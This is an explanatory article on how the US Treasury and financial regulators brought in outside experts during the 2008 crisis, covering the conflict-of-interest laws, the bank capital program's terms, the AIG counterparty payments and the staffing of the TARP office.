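# Outside experts in the US Treasury and financial regulators during the 2008 crisis

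## The 2008 crisis and the ways an outsider could enter government

Between March 2008 and June 2009, during the worst American financial panic since the Great Depression, the US government rescued, bought into or guaranteed much of the country's financial industry, and then paid for the restructuring of two of its three big carmakers. Few civil servants had done such work. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and other agencies brought in people who had: investment bankers, restructuring specialists, asset managers and academic economists, some of them within days. They worked under different types of appointments and contracts, and the type largely determined what they could earn, how long they could stay and which conflict-of-interest laws bound them.

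### From Bear Stearns to the car bankruptcies

The crisis began with home loans, which lenders had bundled into securities and sold around the world. When house prices fell, nobody could say what the securities were worth. Firms that held a lot of them and relied on very short-term borrowing were in the most danger. In March 2008 Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, lost its lenders within days, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with financing from the New York Fed. On 6 September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed much of the country's mortgage debt. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold protection on mortgage securities and could not meet the claims.

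According to Shah (2009), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had had enough of ad hoc rescues after the AIG rescue and asked Congress for a single sum of $700 billion. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September. According to Mondaq's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), the Senate then passed a version with higher deposit insurance and tax benefits, the House accepted it, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 October. The law (EESA) created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and the Office of Financial Stability, a new Treasury office to run it.

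The Troubled Asset Relief Program was named for a plan that the Treasury soon dropped. Swagel (2009), then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, writes that the department did intend to buy hard-to-sell securities from troubled institutions, but turned to injecting capital as the crisis deepened. EESA allowed the change because its definition of a troubled asset covers mortgages, mortgage securities and any other financial instrument whose purchase the Secretary judges necessary for market stability, which could include bank shares. To use that last category, the Secretary must consult the Federal Reserve's chairman and notify Congress in writing. On 28 October the Treasury used the Capital Purchase Program to buy $115 billion of preferred shares in eight large institutions. Preferred shares pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote. By 5 December the Treasury had put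 more than $155 billion into 87 institutions, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (Dodaro, 2008), testimony to the House by the acting head of Congress's audit office. It had also put $40 billion into AIG.

Barack Obama took office on 20 January 2009 and appointed Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, as Treasury secretary. That spring the Federal Reserve led stress tests of the largest banks, estimating what each would lose in a deeper recession and how much new capital it needed. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April and General Motors on 1 June, and the Treasury financed both companies through bankruptcy.

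### Who did what, and what the Treasury lacked

Five agencies recur in this history. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington set the central bank's emergency lending policy. The New York Fed, one of twelve regional Reserve Banks, handled most of the lending, the collateral and the contact with trading desks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits, closed failing banks and, from October 2008, guaranteed newly issued bank debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the investment banks and enforced disclosure rules. It had no rescue fund, but under EESA its chairman sat on the board that reviewed TARP. The Treasury had the Secretary's political authority and, after 3 October, the TARP funds.

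Before that date, no agency could inject capital into the financial system, guarantee its broader liabilities, or take over a failing firm that was not a bank, according to Liang and Metrick's *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis* (2018). The Federal Reserve could lend to banks and, in an emergency, to others, and the FDIC could wind up banks. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, Paulson recalled that he and his colleagues could not even force banks to raise capital and had to rely on persuasion.

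EESA closed part of the legal gap, but the Treasury still had a practical one. It was mainly a policy department that sold government bonds and wrote tax and economic policy. It did not price one-of-a-kind mortgage securities, negotiate investments in private companies or manage a portfolio of what it had bought. Government Executive's *Bailout brings massive hiring, oversight challenges* (2008), published days after the law passed, explained that each security would need separate financial and legal analysis, and that the selling bank would know more about it than the buyer and want the highest price it could get. Robert Litan, a former White House budget official, told the magazine that firms buying on the government's behalf would need "quants", mathematicians and economists who understood how derivatives worked, or the other side would fleece them. The Treasury would also need people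 to hedge the securities it owned against changes in interest rates and to oversee its investments in companies.

Once the Treasury turned to buying bank shares, pricing individual mortgage bonds became less urgent, while setting deal terms and managing its stakes became more important.

People disagreed about how many staff the work required. Treasury officials had given the impression that Wall Street contractors could do most of it, supervised by a couple of dozen employees. Paul Light, a scholar of public administration at New York University, estimated that it needed 1,000 to 1,500 civil servants. The agency that cleaned up after the savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s had about 10,000 staff at its peak, though many of them looked after buildings. Other regulators had limited staff to lend, since the number of federal financial regulatory staff had fallen from more than 20,000 in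 1992 to under 14,000 in 2006. Steve Wallman, a former SEC commissioner, argued that moving these staff would damage the work they left behind, and that it was better to have a few officials oversee outsiders who did this for a living.

The government lacked more than market skill. In the conference draft of his paper, Swagel blamed "chronic disorganization" inside the Treasury and a haphazard policy process across the administration, and hiring good bond traders would fix neither problem.

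### The conflict-of-interest statutes

People with the right skills tended to come from the firms that stood to gain or lose, and they often still owned shares in them. The main rule for such conflicts is a criminal law, Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which forbids federal officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser with no power to decide can still break the law. A particular matter is something with a definite focus, such as a contract, an application or a claim, so broad economic policy generally falls outside the rule.

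The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organization that the official currently serves as director, partner or employee, and any organization with which the official is negotiating a job. It does not cover former employers, so a banker who left a firm and kept no shares, options or other claim on it has no conflict under section 208 when that firm asks for money. A separate regulation, which has no criminal penalties, fills part of this gap. For a year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of matters involving it if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality, unless the agency gives permission.

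An official with a conflict of interest has three lawful options: recusal (staying out of the matter), divestiture (selling the asset), or a waiver. To get a waiver, the official must fully disclose the interest and obtain a written decision beforehand, from whoever made the appointment, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the work. Anyone may ask the agency for a copy of the waiver, with some redactions. Blanket exemptions cover trivial holdings. Temporary employees on advisory committees face a looser test, under which the appointing official need only certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential for conflict.

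Each way of handling a conflict of interest has a drawback in an emergency. Recusal keeps experts from working on the firms they know best, divestiture can mean selling bank shares in a crash, and a waiver leaves the conflict in place with an official's approval.

Section 209 bars anyone from topping up an official's government salary for doing the government's work, although officials may stay in a former employer's pension or benefit plan.

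Section 207 restricts what officials may do after they leave government. It permanently bans them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf, with intent to influence, about a matter that involved specific parties and that they personally worked on. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel* calls this a ban on "switching sides". For matters that were only under the official's responsibility in the last year of service, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials, a group defined mostly by pay, may not lobby their old department on any matter for one year. For cabinet secretaries, this ban lasts two years and also covers lobbying top appointees in other departments. Because these limits apply only to contacts with the government, they do not stop a former Treasury official from joining a bank the next day and advising it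 in private.

These rules only partly covered the New York Fed. Section 208 expressly names the directors, officers and employees of Federal Reserve banks, but sections 207 and 209 do not mention them. The limits on people leaving the New York Fed therefore came mainly from a separate banking statute covering senior examiners and from the bank's own code of conduct.

### The ways in

A Senate-confirmed post carried the most formal authority and ordinarily took the longest to fill. EESA put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary at the head of the Office of Financial Stability but let the Secretary name an interim head without a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* notes that Paulson chose Neel Kashkari, who was already an assistant secretary, as interim head on 6 October, three days after the law passed. A secretary could also avoid Senate confirmation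 by appointing a counselor, a political appointee who advises and negotiates in the secretary's name.

Below that level, federal agencies normally advertise a job, then rate and rank the applicants. The government's personnel office then hoped to cut the whole process to 80 days. EESA gave the Treasury at most 45 days to publish its methods for pricing assets and choosing asset managers, so even if the Treasury had met the 80-day target, its first recruits would have arrived after the main design decisions. Congress therefore gave the Secretary direct-hire authority, which removes the rating and ranking. Government Executive's *Treasury is mum on new hires to manage bailout* (2008) reported that this allowed Paulson to fill posts faster. Schedule A appointments, which are for jobs where examining candidates is impractical, skip competitive examination altogether. Managers could be given limited-term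 posts in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, which last up to three years and cannot be renewed.

Other routes were temporary. A detailee is an employee on loan from one government office to another. A special government employee (SGE) is someone whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365, paid or unpaid. A recruit working five days a week reaches 130 days in six months, and the crisis lasted much longer than that. SGE is a legal status rather than a hiring method, so an SGE might also hold a Schedule A appointment. Academics could come on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets a university keep a professor on its payroll during a federal assignment of up to two years that can be extended once.

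Finally, the Treasury could buy services from an individual or a firm. It could hire a firm by ordinary contract or designate a financial institution as its financial agent, outside the usual procurement rules. This could happen very fast. The Treasury asked asset managers for bids on 6 October and closed the bidding two days later.

| Way in | What set the speed | Pay | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
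| Senate-confirmed post | Senate vote, unless the Secretary names an interim head | Executive pay scale, fixed by law | Sections 207, 208 and 209, with the senior limits |
| Unconfirmed counselor | The Secretary's choice and vetting | Federal scale | Sections 207, 208 and 209 |
| Direct hire | Advertisement, but no rating or ranking | Federal scale | Sections 207, 208 and 209 |
| Schedule A | No competitive examination | Federal scale | Sections 207, 208 and 209 |
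| Limited-term senior executive | No permanent competition; three years at most | Cap of $191,300 in 2008, according to Government Executive | Sections 207, 208 and 209, usually with the one-year senior limit |
| Detail | Agreement between two offices | Existing salary | Sections 207, 208 and 209, already in force |
| Special government employee | Quick appointment; 130 days in a year | Federal rate or none; outside salary allowed | Section 208; section 207, but no one-year senior limit for those who serve under 60 days; not section 209 |
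| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agreement with the university | University salary, which the agency may reimburse | Largely those of a federal employee |
| Individual contractor | Negotiation of a contract | Negotiated | Mainly the contract |
| Hired firm | Bidding, in days if urgent | Negotiated fees | The contract and special TARP rules |

Few of these rules apply to individual contractors. Sections 207, 208 and 209 cover officers and employees, and a true independent contractor is neither. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics took the position in its *Ethics Guidance* that contractor staff are generally not subject to the ethical standards for executive branch employees, although other laws, regulations or the contract itself may restrict them. Bribery law, for example, extends to anyone acting on behalf of the United States. Clark writes in *Ethics for an Outsourced Government* that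 an employee whose recommendation could affect her own finances risks discipline and even prosecution, while only a few of the government's ethics restrictions apply to contractor personnel.

Calling an expert a "contractor" does not always establish whether section 208 applies. EESA let the Treasury obtain services under section 3109 of Title 5, the general authority for hiring temporary experts and consultants, and agencies use that section both to sign contracts and to make short appointments. An expert with an appointment is a government employee, usually an SGE, and section 208 applies in full. An expert with a genuine contract may do similar work without being subject to it. The program that put capital into the banks had both employees and contractors. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton 2018) identifies David Nason as an assistant secretary at the time, Jeremiah Norton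 as a deputy assistant secretary, and Dan Jester as a contractor.

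## Former Goldman Sachs bankers around Secretary Paulson

Paulson was chief executive of Goldman Sachs, the Wall Street investment bank, before he became Treasury secretary in 2006. During 2008 he hired several people who had worked with him there. Some of them helped design the program that put capital into the banks, and one led the Treasury's work on AIG. Goldman received $10 billion from the bank program and, by the widest count, $12.9 billion from AIG after the government rescued it. Since then, critics have accused Paulson's circle of favoring its old firm.

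### The recruits and their terms

Ken Wilson headed the Goldman group that advised other financial companies. In the summer of 2008 he joined the Treasury as an unpaid, short-term contractor, planning to stay until President Bush left office in January, according to *Wilson '69 takes U.S. Treasury post* in The Dartmouth, his old college's student newspaper. Bush offered him the job by phone. A Treasury spokeswoman told the paper that Paulson wanted "in-depth analysis on financial markets" from Wilson, and that the department had considered a broad range of people before choosing him for his market expertise and dedication to public service. Wilson was also an old friend of Paulson's. They met at Dartmouth, Paulson helped bring him to Goldman in 1998, and they went fishing together in the Bahamas every year.

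Wilson's contacts were probably as useful as his analysis. Paulson had to persuade chief executives to raise capital, and Wilson had advised many of them. But the mortgage crisis had hit some of his former clients hard, including Wachovia and National City.

Dan Jester, Goldman's deputy chief financial officer until he left in 2005, was also a contractor, but a paid one. A federal database showed $30,000 for six months of consulting, according to ProPublica's *Treasury's 'Point Man' on AIG Bailout That Benefited Goldman, Owned Goldman Stock*. Former Goldman bankers Steve Shafran and Neel Kashkari, the future head of the TARP office, also advised Paulson.

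The pay can't have attracted Wilson or Jester. The arrangement let the Treasury move quickly. It also meant that most ethics rules for employees didn't apply to either man, which became important later.

Colleagues who had never worked on Wall Street gave some of the better evidence that the Treasury needed such people. They told The New Republic that the department could not get through a crisis like this without Wall Street alumni, because they themselves did not know enough about how large financial institutions and their balance sheets worked.

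### How the bank capital program took shape

On 3 October, the day TARP became law, Paulson asked his staff how soon the Treasury could start buying the banks' bad assets. He then told Jester and his Treasury colleagues Nason and Norton to "figure out a way we can put equity into these companies." He had resisted this for months because he disliked anything that resembled nationalization and feared that talk of government ownership would frighten investors, who had just watched the government take rights to about 80 percent of AIG. Jester and colleagues write that in late September they and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Paulson that solving the crisis would most likely require capital injections, and that he agreed.

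The team had ten days, and advisers expected that even small test auctions of mortgage securities could not start before December. The team also thought that putting capital into banks would do more than buying their assets. A dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets removed only a dollar of assets from a bank.

The biggest constraint on the design was that even the new law did not let the Treasury force a bank to take its money. If only weak banks took it, accepting would suggest that a bank was weak, and its lenders might withdraw their money. The team therefore wanted healthy banks to join, so it had to offer terms they would accept. An early version would have matched any private capital a bank raised, but the team dropped it because investors had stopped buying shares in even the strongest banks.

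The government would buy preferred shares, which carried no vote. Officials would therefore not have to sit on boards or take sides in shareholder disputes, and healthy banks would be less reluctant to have the government as an investor. Preferred shareholders also rank ahead of common shareholders, which made repayment more likely. But many investors doubted that preferred shares would absorb losses as well as common stock. Jester and colleagues reply that the Treasury could agree to convert them to common stock later, as it did at Citigroup and AIG.

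The team first planned a dividend of 5 percent that would rise by about one percentage point for each year a bank kept the money. Paulson then consulted others, including the investor Warren Buffett, who also supported preferred shares on favorable terms. The final dividend was 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. Five percent was less than the banks would have had to pay in the market, and the increase to 9 percent gave them a reason to repay.

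EESA also required the Treasury to take warrants, which are rights to buy a company's common stock at a fixed price. The Treasury's warrants lasted ten years and covered stock worth 15 percent of its investment, at the stock's average price over the previous 20 days. If a bank received $10 billion, the Treasury could buy $1.5 billion of its stock at that price and would profit if the shares recovered. A bank could halve the warrants by raising enough private capital before the end of 2009.

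Every bank got the same contract, whatever its condition. Each could sell shares to the Treasury worth between 1 and 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier loans count for more), up to $25 billion. Uniform terms were quick to apply and did not reveal to the market which banks the government thought were weak. Banks could keep paying dividends to existing shareholders but could not increase them. The team chose not to add limits on executive pay beyond those in the law because it feared that banks would not take part.

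The team insisted that a bank would still owe any dividends it missed. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, shares with that feature did not count toward Tier 1 capital, the main measure of a bank's strength. The Federal Reserve changed its rules to count them.

To limit political interference, the Treasury let the New York Fed choose the first nine banks and the amounts. On 13 October Paulson called their chief executives to the Treasury and asked for an immediate decision. Each had a separate office where he could talk to his board and lawyers. All nine accepted, taking $125 billion in total. Their banks held 55 percent of American banking assets and included both Goldman and the far weaker Citigroup. The FDIC began guaranteeing new bank debt the next day. The program eventually reached 707 institutions in 48 states.

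### How generous the terms were

The Treasury's terms for Goldman can be compared directly with those a private investor got. In September 2008 Buffett agreed to buy $5 billion of Goldman's preferred shares, which paid a 10 percent dividend and came with warrants for $5 billion of common stock. A few weeks later the Treasury invested $10 billion in Goldman at 5 percent, with warrants for $1.5 billion. Buffett therefore got twice the dividend and more than six times the warrants for each dollar invested. He already had a stake in Goldman when the Treasury set its terms, so Paulson was taking advice on them from someone who would gain if they were generous to the bank.

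In *Valuing TARP Acquisitions* (February 2009), the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to oversee TARP, compared what the Treasury had paid for assets with their market value at the time. The panel found that in the ten largest transactions, the Treasury received assets worth an average of $66 for every $100 it spent. Over the first $254 billion of TARP money, the shortfall was $78 billion.

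That average combines the standard bank program with the emergency rescues of AIG and Citigroup, where nobody expected a fair price. ProPublica's *Watchdog* reported that the bank program accounted for at least $43 billion of the shortfall. The Treasury had put about $194 billion into banks on the standard terms by then, so the subsidy was roughly 22 cents per dollar invested. It was about 58 cents per dollar on the other $60 billion, which went to AIG and Citigroup.

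The terms were generous to the banks, and Jester and colleagues do not deny it. They argue that the terms had to be generous to get all the banks to take part. Buffett could pick one bank and walk away if it refused his price, but the Treasury wanted strong and weak banks to sign the same contract on the same day. A strong bank would have had no reason to take expensive money it didn't need. The panel itself accepted that the Treasury might have had valid policy reasons for paying too much.

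This explains why the terms had to be more generous than Buffett's, but it doesn't show that they had to be as generous as they were. All nine banks agreed at a single meeting, with their regulators in the room, which suggests the Treasury could have asked for somewhat more. It had less power over the hundreds of smaller banks that came later, and they got the same contract.

Two economists at the University of Chicago, Veronesi and Zingales (2010), estimated in *Paulson's gift* that the package announced that October weekend, including the debt guarantee, raised the value of the banks' shares and debt by $130 billion. They put the cost to taxpayers at $21 billion to $44 billion, for a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift* explains that the gain could be so much larger than the subsidy because some banks were at risk of a run, and the rescue preserved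 value that bankruptcy would have destroyed. Veronesi and Zingales estimated the loss from bankruptcy at 22 percent of a bank's enterprise value, though they inferred it from only a few banks.

Their estimate changed a great deal before publication. An early draft, quoted in *“Paulson's Gift”: A Review of the Bailout* (2009), put the taxpayers' cost at $112 billion to $135 billion against a gain of $109 billion, and concluded that the plan created no value in the banking sector. The published figures deserve more weight, but such a large revision shows how much the answer depends on the method.

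Defenders of the program point out that the government made a profit. Jester and colleagues, citing Treasury figures from September 2018, write that it committed $250 billion to this and the other direct bank programs and received $275 billion back. Eight of the first nine recipients had repaid by December 2009. These results disprove the many forecasts of steep losses, but they don't contradict the oversight panel, which priced the shares as a buyer would have during the panic, when nobody knew whether the banks would survive. A 10 percent gain over several years is a small reward for that risk, given that Buffett stood to earn 10 percent in the first year alone.

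None of this shows that Goldman received special treatment. It signed the same contract as its competitors, and the New York Fed decided how much it got. Veronesi and Zingales found that bondholders of the three former investment banks, including Goldman, gained a lot, but those banks depended heavily on short-term borrowing, so any plan that stopped a run would have helped their creditors. The evidence does support the charge that the Treasury was generous to the whole industry, as one might expect from a team that knew the banks' point of view well.

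### Paying AIG's counterparties in full

AIG is a more serious case because the money went to particular banks in very different amounts. Its Financial Products unit had sold credit default swaps, contracts under which AIG would compensate the buyer if a bond failed. Many of the bonds were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of mortgage securities and other debt. When the bonds lost value or rating agencies downgraded AIG, it had to give the banks that had bought the swaps more cash as collateral. These payments were using up the money the New York Fed had lent it.

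Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructed what happened next in *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011). By early November 2008, AIG had posted about $30.3 billion of collateral on mortgage-related CDOs with a face value of $71.5 billion, spread across about 20 counterparties. It was due to announce a large loss on 10 November. Officials wanted a solution in place by that morning because they expected the rating agencies to respond by downgrading AIG, which would trigger more collateral demands.

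The New York Fed and its advisers considered three designs:

- A new company would buy the CDOs from the banks with money from the New York Fed and AIG, and the banks would cancel their swaps.
- The banks would sell their CDOs to such a company but put in some of the money themselves.
- The banks would keep their CDOs, and a new company would take over AIG's side of the swaps. The collateral that the banks already held would help to fund it.

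The New York Fed chose the first and called the company Maiden Lane III. It lent the company $24.3 billion, and AIG put in $5 billion. The banks kept about $35 billion of collateral they already held and received another $27.1 billion, which together equaled the full face value of their CDOs, $62.1 billion. According to GAO, the New York Fed had turned down plans that could have made its loan smaller or safer. Officials told GAO that the design they chose was the only one available in the time they had.

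The Federal Reserve Board had approved the plan to pay AIG's counterparties expecting the New York Fed to negotiate a discount. AIG had been trying to settle with the banks for weeks until the New York Fed told it on 31 October to stop. *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010), a partisan report by Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that relies heavily on an official audit, describes the talks that followed. On 6 and 7 November New York Fed staff contacted eight large counterparties, with instructions to stress that concessions were voluntary. UBS offered 2 percent if all the others did the same, but the other seven refused. Geithner, still president of the New York Fed, then agreed to pay in full. "I don't know why we even bothered to ask," Tom Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, later told the committee's staff.

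Goldman's experience suggests that the banks felt little pressure to make concessions to AIG. According to a passage from the audit reproduced on Goldman's website, the bank recalled only one phone call in which concessions came up. Goldman refused because it had bought AIG's swaps to offset the risk of similar protection it had sold to clients. It would still have owed those clients the full amount, so it would have lost money on any discount to AIG.

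AIG (2009) published a list of the payments that March, under pressure from Congress. Goldman received $5.6 billion of the $27.1 billion, second to Société Générale of France, which received $6.9 billion. Merrill Lynch received $3.1 billion. Banks based outside the United States received about $17 billion. The better-known figure of $12.9 billion for Goldman includes other money AIG paid it after the rescue, such as collateral it posted before these payments.

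Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for TARP, issued the audit in November 2009. He found that the New York Fed had made only "limited efforts" to win concessions (O'Hara, 2009, *TARP Watchdog*). He also concluded that the rescue had "effectively transferred tens of billions of dollars of cash from the government" to the counterparties (PropertyCasualty360, 2009, *Fed Flaws Cited in AIG Bailout Activity*). Senior officials, however, insisted that helping the counterparties had not been a consideration.

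Barofsky particularly criticized the decision to treat every counterparty alike, which in effect gave each of them a veto. The law barred two French banks, Société Générale and Calyon, from agreeing to a voluntary discount. American banks faced no such restriction, and many had just taken billions in public money. According to *Sigtarp report criticises New York Fed*, Barofsky thought the New York Fed should have offered them different terms and used its leverage as their regulator. The New York Fed replied that it had little leverage and that using its supervisory power this way would have been improper.

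The New York Fed's point about leverage is strong. A creditor accepts less when the alternative is bankruptcy, and the government had spent two months showing it would not let AIG go bankrupt. Officials told GAO that insisting on discounts against the banks' opposition would have seriously endangered the effort to stabilize AIG. Sarah Dahlgren, who oversaw AIG for the New York Fed, said "this was not about the banks" and that the purpose was to prevent AIG's disorderly collapse.

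Critics compared the deal with Chrysler, whose lenders took losses the following year, but those lenders faced a bankruptcy that the government was prepared to let happen. Ryan Chittum also wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that outside advisers' plans could have saved taxpayers $30 billion, and objected that AIG had to give up its right to sue the banks over the swaps. That waiver is harder to defend, since officials could have stopped the collateral demands without it.

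If every bank had matched UBS's offer, the discount would have saved about $1.2 billion. The much larger savings figure depends on the banks accepting a structure that none of them had reason to want.

People also disagree about whether the public lost money. By September 2009 the CDOs were worth $25.3 billion and the New York Fed's loan stood at $19.3 billion, so the loan looked safe. The Republican staff answered that this comparison left out the $35 billion of collateral, which AIG, about 80 percent owned by taxpayers, might have recovered if the bonds had regained their value. Both arguments hold up, since the New York Fed protected its own loan but AIG paid a high price to end the contracts.

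Secrecy made the suspicion worse. The New York Fed's lawyers crossed out a sentence in one of AIG's draft filings that would have revealed the payment at full value, and the banks' names stayed out of public filings for months. GAO found that the New York Fed influenced AIG's filings but did not direct the company on what to disclose. Members of both parties were angry. Edolphus Towns, the Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing *The Federal Bailout of AIG* (2011), said Wall Street had "looted the corpse".

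### Jester's shares

Paulson told the same hearing that he had strongly supported the rescue of AIG but had no part in the decisions about its counterparties, which he said the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board had handled (*Testimony by Henry M. Paulson*, 2010). However, the Treasury put $40 billion of TARP money into AIG as part of the same restructuring. Jester, the Treasury's lead official on AIG, worked from the company's offices for a time. During two months that autumn, Geithner spoke to him by phone 103 times, more than to anyone except Paulson.

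Several people who knew about Jester's finances told the *New York Times* that he still owned Goldman stock at the time, according to ProPublica's 2010 summary of the newspaper's investigation. Section 208 would have barred an employee with those shares from working on AIG's payments to Goldman without a waiver, but Jester was exempt because he was an outside contractor. His spokesperson said he had followed an ethics plan to avoid conflicts with all of his stock holdings.

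The evidence ProPublica quoted does not fully support its claim that Jester "advocated for full repayment". The documents show that he opposed structures that would have required the banks to return cash to AIG, and they do not show him pressing for a discount. He may have believed, as the New York Fed's officials did, that the banks would refuse and that time was running out. The phone records show that he was close to the decision, but not what he recommended. Chittum also wrongly described him as "fresh-from-Goldman", since he had left the bank three years earlier.

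Jester's contractor status is the weakest point in the Treasury's defense, even if his advice was sound. A waiver would have created a written decision that outsiders could request, but the public has only a spokesperson's description of an ethics plan. The same problem applies to the bank program, which Jester helped design and which paid Goldman $10 billion, though its uniform terms left him less room to favor anyone.

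### Paulson's waiver and his calls to Goldman

Paulson had more formal restrictions. He had sold his Goldman shares on taking office and signed an ethics agreement in 2006 meant to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. On 17 September 2008, the day after the AIG rescue, he received permission to deal with matters involving Goldman. The reason given was that the government's interest in his participation "clearly outweighs the concern" that a reasonable person might question the government's integrity (Wechsler 2009, *Hiring Experts and Giving Ethics Waivers*). Paulson later told Congress that recusing himself would have been wrong (Channel 4, *Paulson and Goldman Sachs*).

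Wechsler, who worked on government ethics for the nonprofit City Ethics, thought the waiver balanced the competing interests correctly but was granted through a poor process. The Treasury's own legal office, which reported to Paulson, approved his request by email. Channel 4 attributed the decision to a White House lawyer. Other reports mention more than one waiver, so both offices may have signed. Wechsler objected mainly to the timing, because Paulson had already backed the AIG rescue, which helped Goldman, one of AIG's largest counterparties. The rescue was formally a matter between the Federal Reserve and AIG, so it isn't clear that the 2006 agreement covered it.

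Paulson's official calendars show that he spoke to Lloyd Blankfein, his successor at Goldman, 26 times in 2007 and 2008 before the waiver, and 24 times between 16 and 21 September 2008, according to a wire report in elEconomista about another *New York Times* investigation. Two of the calls on 17 September came before the waiver. SHINE's *Paulson caught in controversy over conversations with Goldman CEO* reported that he spoke to John Mack of Morgan Stanley, which was in a more precarious position, 12 times in the same six days.

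Paulson's spokeswoman said he needed to follow events such as the freeze in money market funds and deal with a "crisis of confidence" in the remaining investment banks. Goldman said the two men had discussed Lehman's London operations and the disorder in the money markets. elEconomista also quoted Paulson telling Congress that he had "operated very consistently" within his ethics guidelines. Nobody has published a record of the conversations, so outsiders cannot check any of these accounts.

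The New Republic doubted that Paulson meant to help Goldman. It was more concerned that he was hearing Goldman's view of the crisis more than anyone else's, because someone desperate for information calls the people he knows. Blankfein could influence him without asking for anything, by describing events as they looked from Goldman. The magazine suggested that Congress or an independent board should subpoena such conversations afterward and make the official show that he had not favored his old firm. It admitted that this might make officials too cautious about seeking information in a crisis, but thought they would more likely replace some calls to former colleagues with calls to other people.

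## Staffing the office that ran the bailout

Paulson's team designed the bank program in ten days. The Office of Financial Stability (OFS), which the Treasury set up on 6 October 2008, had to run it. Hundreds of banks would apply, and the office had to close each purchase, collect the dividends and check that the banks kept to their terms. Most of its staff in the first few months were civil servants on loan, not recruits from Wall Street.

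### The people in charge

Neel Kashkari, the office's first head, came from Goldman Sachs. Risk.net's *Paulson picks GS alumnus to run bailout* reports that he worked in the bank's San Francisco office, leading its investment banking for IT security companies, until he joined the Treasury in 2006 as Paulson's adviser. That specialty had little to do with mortgage securities. His two years at the Treasury, most recently as an assistant secretary for international economics, were probably more useful preparation.

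Under Kashkari, five chiefs handled investments, risk, finances, compliance and homeownership, which meant reducing foreclosures. The Treasury needed them immediately, so it looked for people already in government who could take the jobs temporarily and build a structure for others to inherit. GAO listed where the interim chiefs came from:

- the Federal Reserve
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks
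- the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances exports
- the Community Development Financial Institutions Fund, part of the Treasury
- the International Monetary Fund

Gene Dodaro, GAO's acting head, later wrote that the Treasury had also drawn interim chiefs from the private sector, but none of these five employers was a private company.

The office was 15 weeks old when Obama took over. Kashkari stayed on at the request of Obama's transition team. The interim chief investment officer agreed to remain for up to two months, and a deputy on loan from the Bureau of the Public Debt took over compliance. The Treasury replaced the manager of the bank program in early January but briefly kept the previous manager on to hand over the work.

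By mid-June 2009 Kashkari had left, and the Senate had not yet confirmed a successor. Herbert Allison, a former president of Merrill Lynch, then took the job. Around the program's first anniversary he told the Senate Banking Committee that the financial system "remains fragile", according to POGO's *TARP Turns One Year Old, but Still Experiencing Growing Pains*. Timothy Massad, a corporate lawyer, succeeded him in 2010.

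### How many staff, and where they came from

On 21 November 2008, seven weeks after the law passed, the office had about 48 people, of whom five were permanent employees and 43 were detailees. GAO tracked how this balance changed in later reports, counting people on limited-term appointments as permanent staff.

| Date | On loan | Permanent | Total | Treasury's estimate of staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
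| 21 November 2008 | 43 | 5 | 48 | about 130 |
| 26 January 2009 | 52 | 38 | 90 | 131 |
| Mid-March 2009 | 36 | 77 | 113 | 196 |
| 8 June 2009 | 29 | 137 | 166 | 225 |

By October 2009 the office had close to 200 staff, according to GAO.

The Treasury had hoped to reach its first staffing target by the end of December 2008, but it missed the date and then raised the target. Between late January and mid-March the office gained 23 people while its estimated need grew by 65, so its shortfall grew by 42. In the meantime, the new administration had announced several more programs, including a large one for homeowners.

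Detailees made up about 90 percent of the staff in November and 58 percent in January. Of the 36 still there in March, 16 came from the four bank regulators, including ten from the Federal Reserve Board. Dodaro also lists detailees from the SEC, the Internal Revenue Service, the State Department and the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau. The Treasury agreed to reimburse some of these agencies for assignments lasting from 30 days to two years.

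Most of the permanent staff had also come from government. In March, 50 of the 77 had moved from elsewhere in the Treasury or another federal agency, including 12 detailees who had taken permanent jobs. The other 27, about a quarter of the whole office, came from the private sector, though not necessarily from banks.

These numbers show who ran the program day to day, but not who had the most influence over it. Jester and his colleagues had settled the terms for the banks before the office had much of a staff. The headcount also excludes the contractors the office relied on, and the Treasury lawyers, budget staff and personnel officers who gave it part of their time. The office itself was not staffed mainly by bankers, but that does not mean Wall Street had little say in the bailout.

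The office could handle many banks with a small staff because regulators did much of the work. A bank applied to its main federal regulator, which reviewed the application. If the bank was strong, the regulator recommended approval to the office's investment committee. Weaker cases went first to a council of the four bank regulators. Kashkari made the final decision. By 23 January 2009 the Treasury had invested in 317 institutions this way, all on standard terms, so it didn't have to negotiate with each bank.

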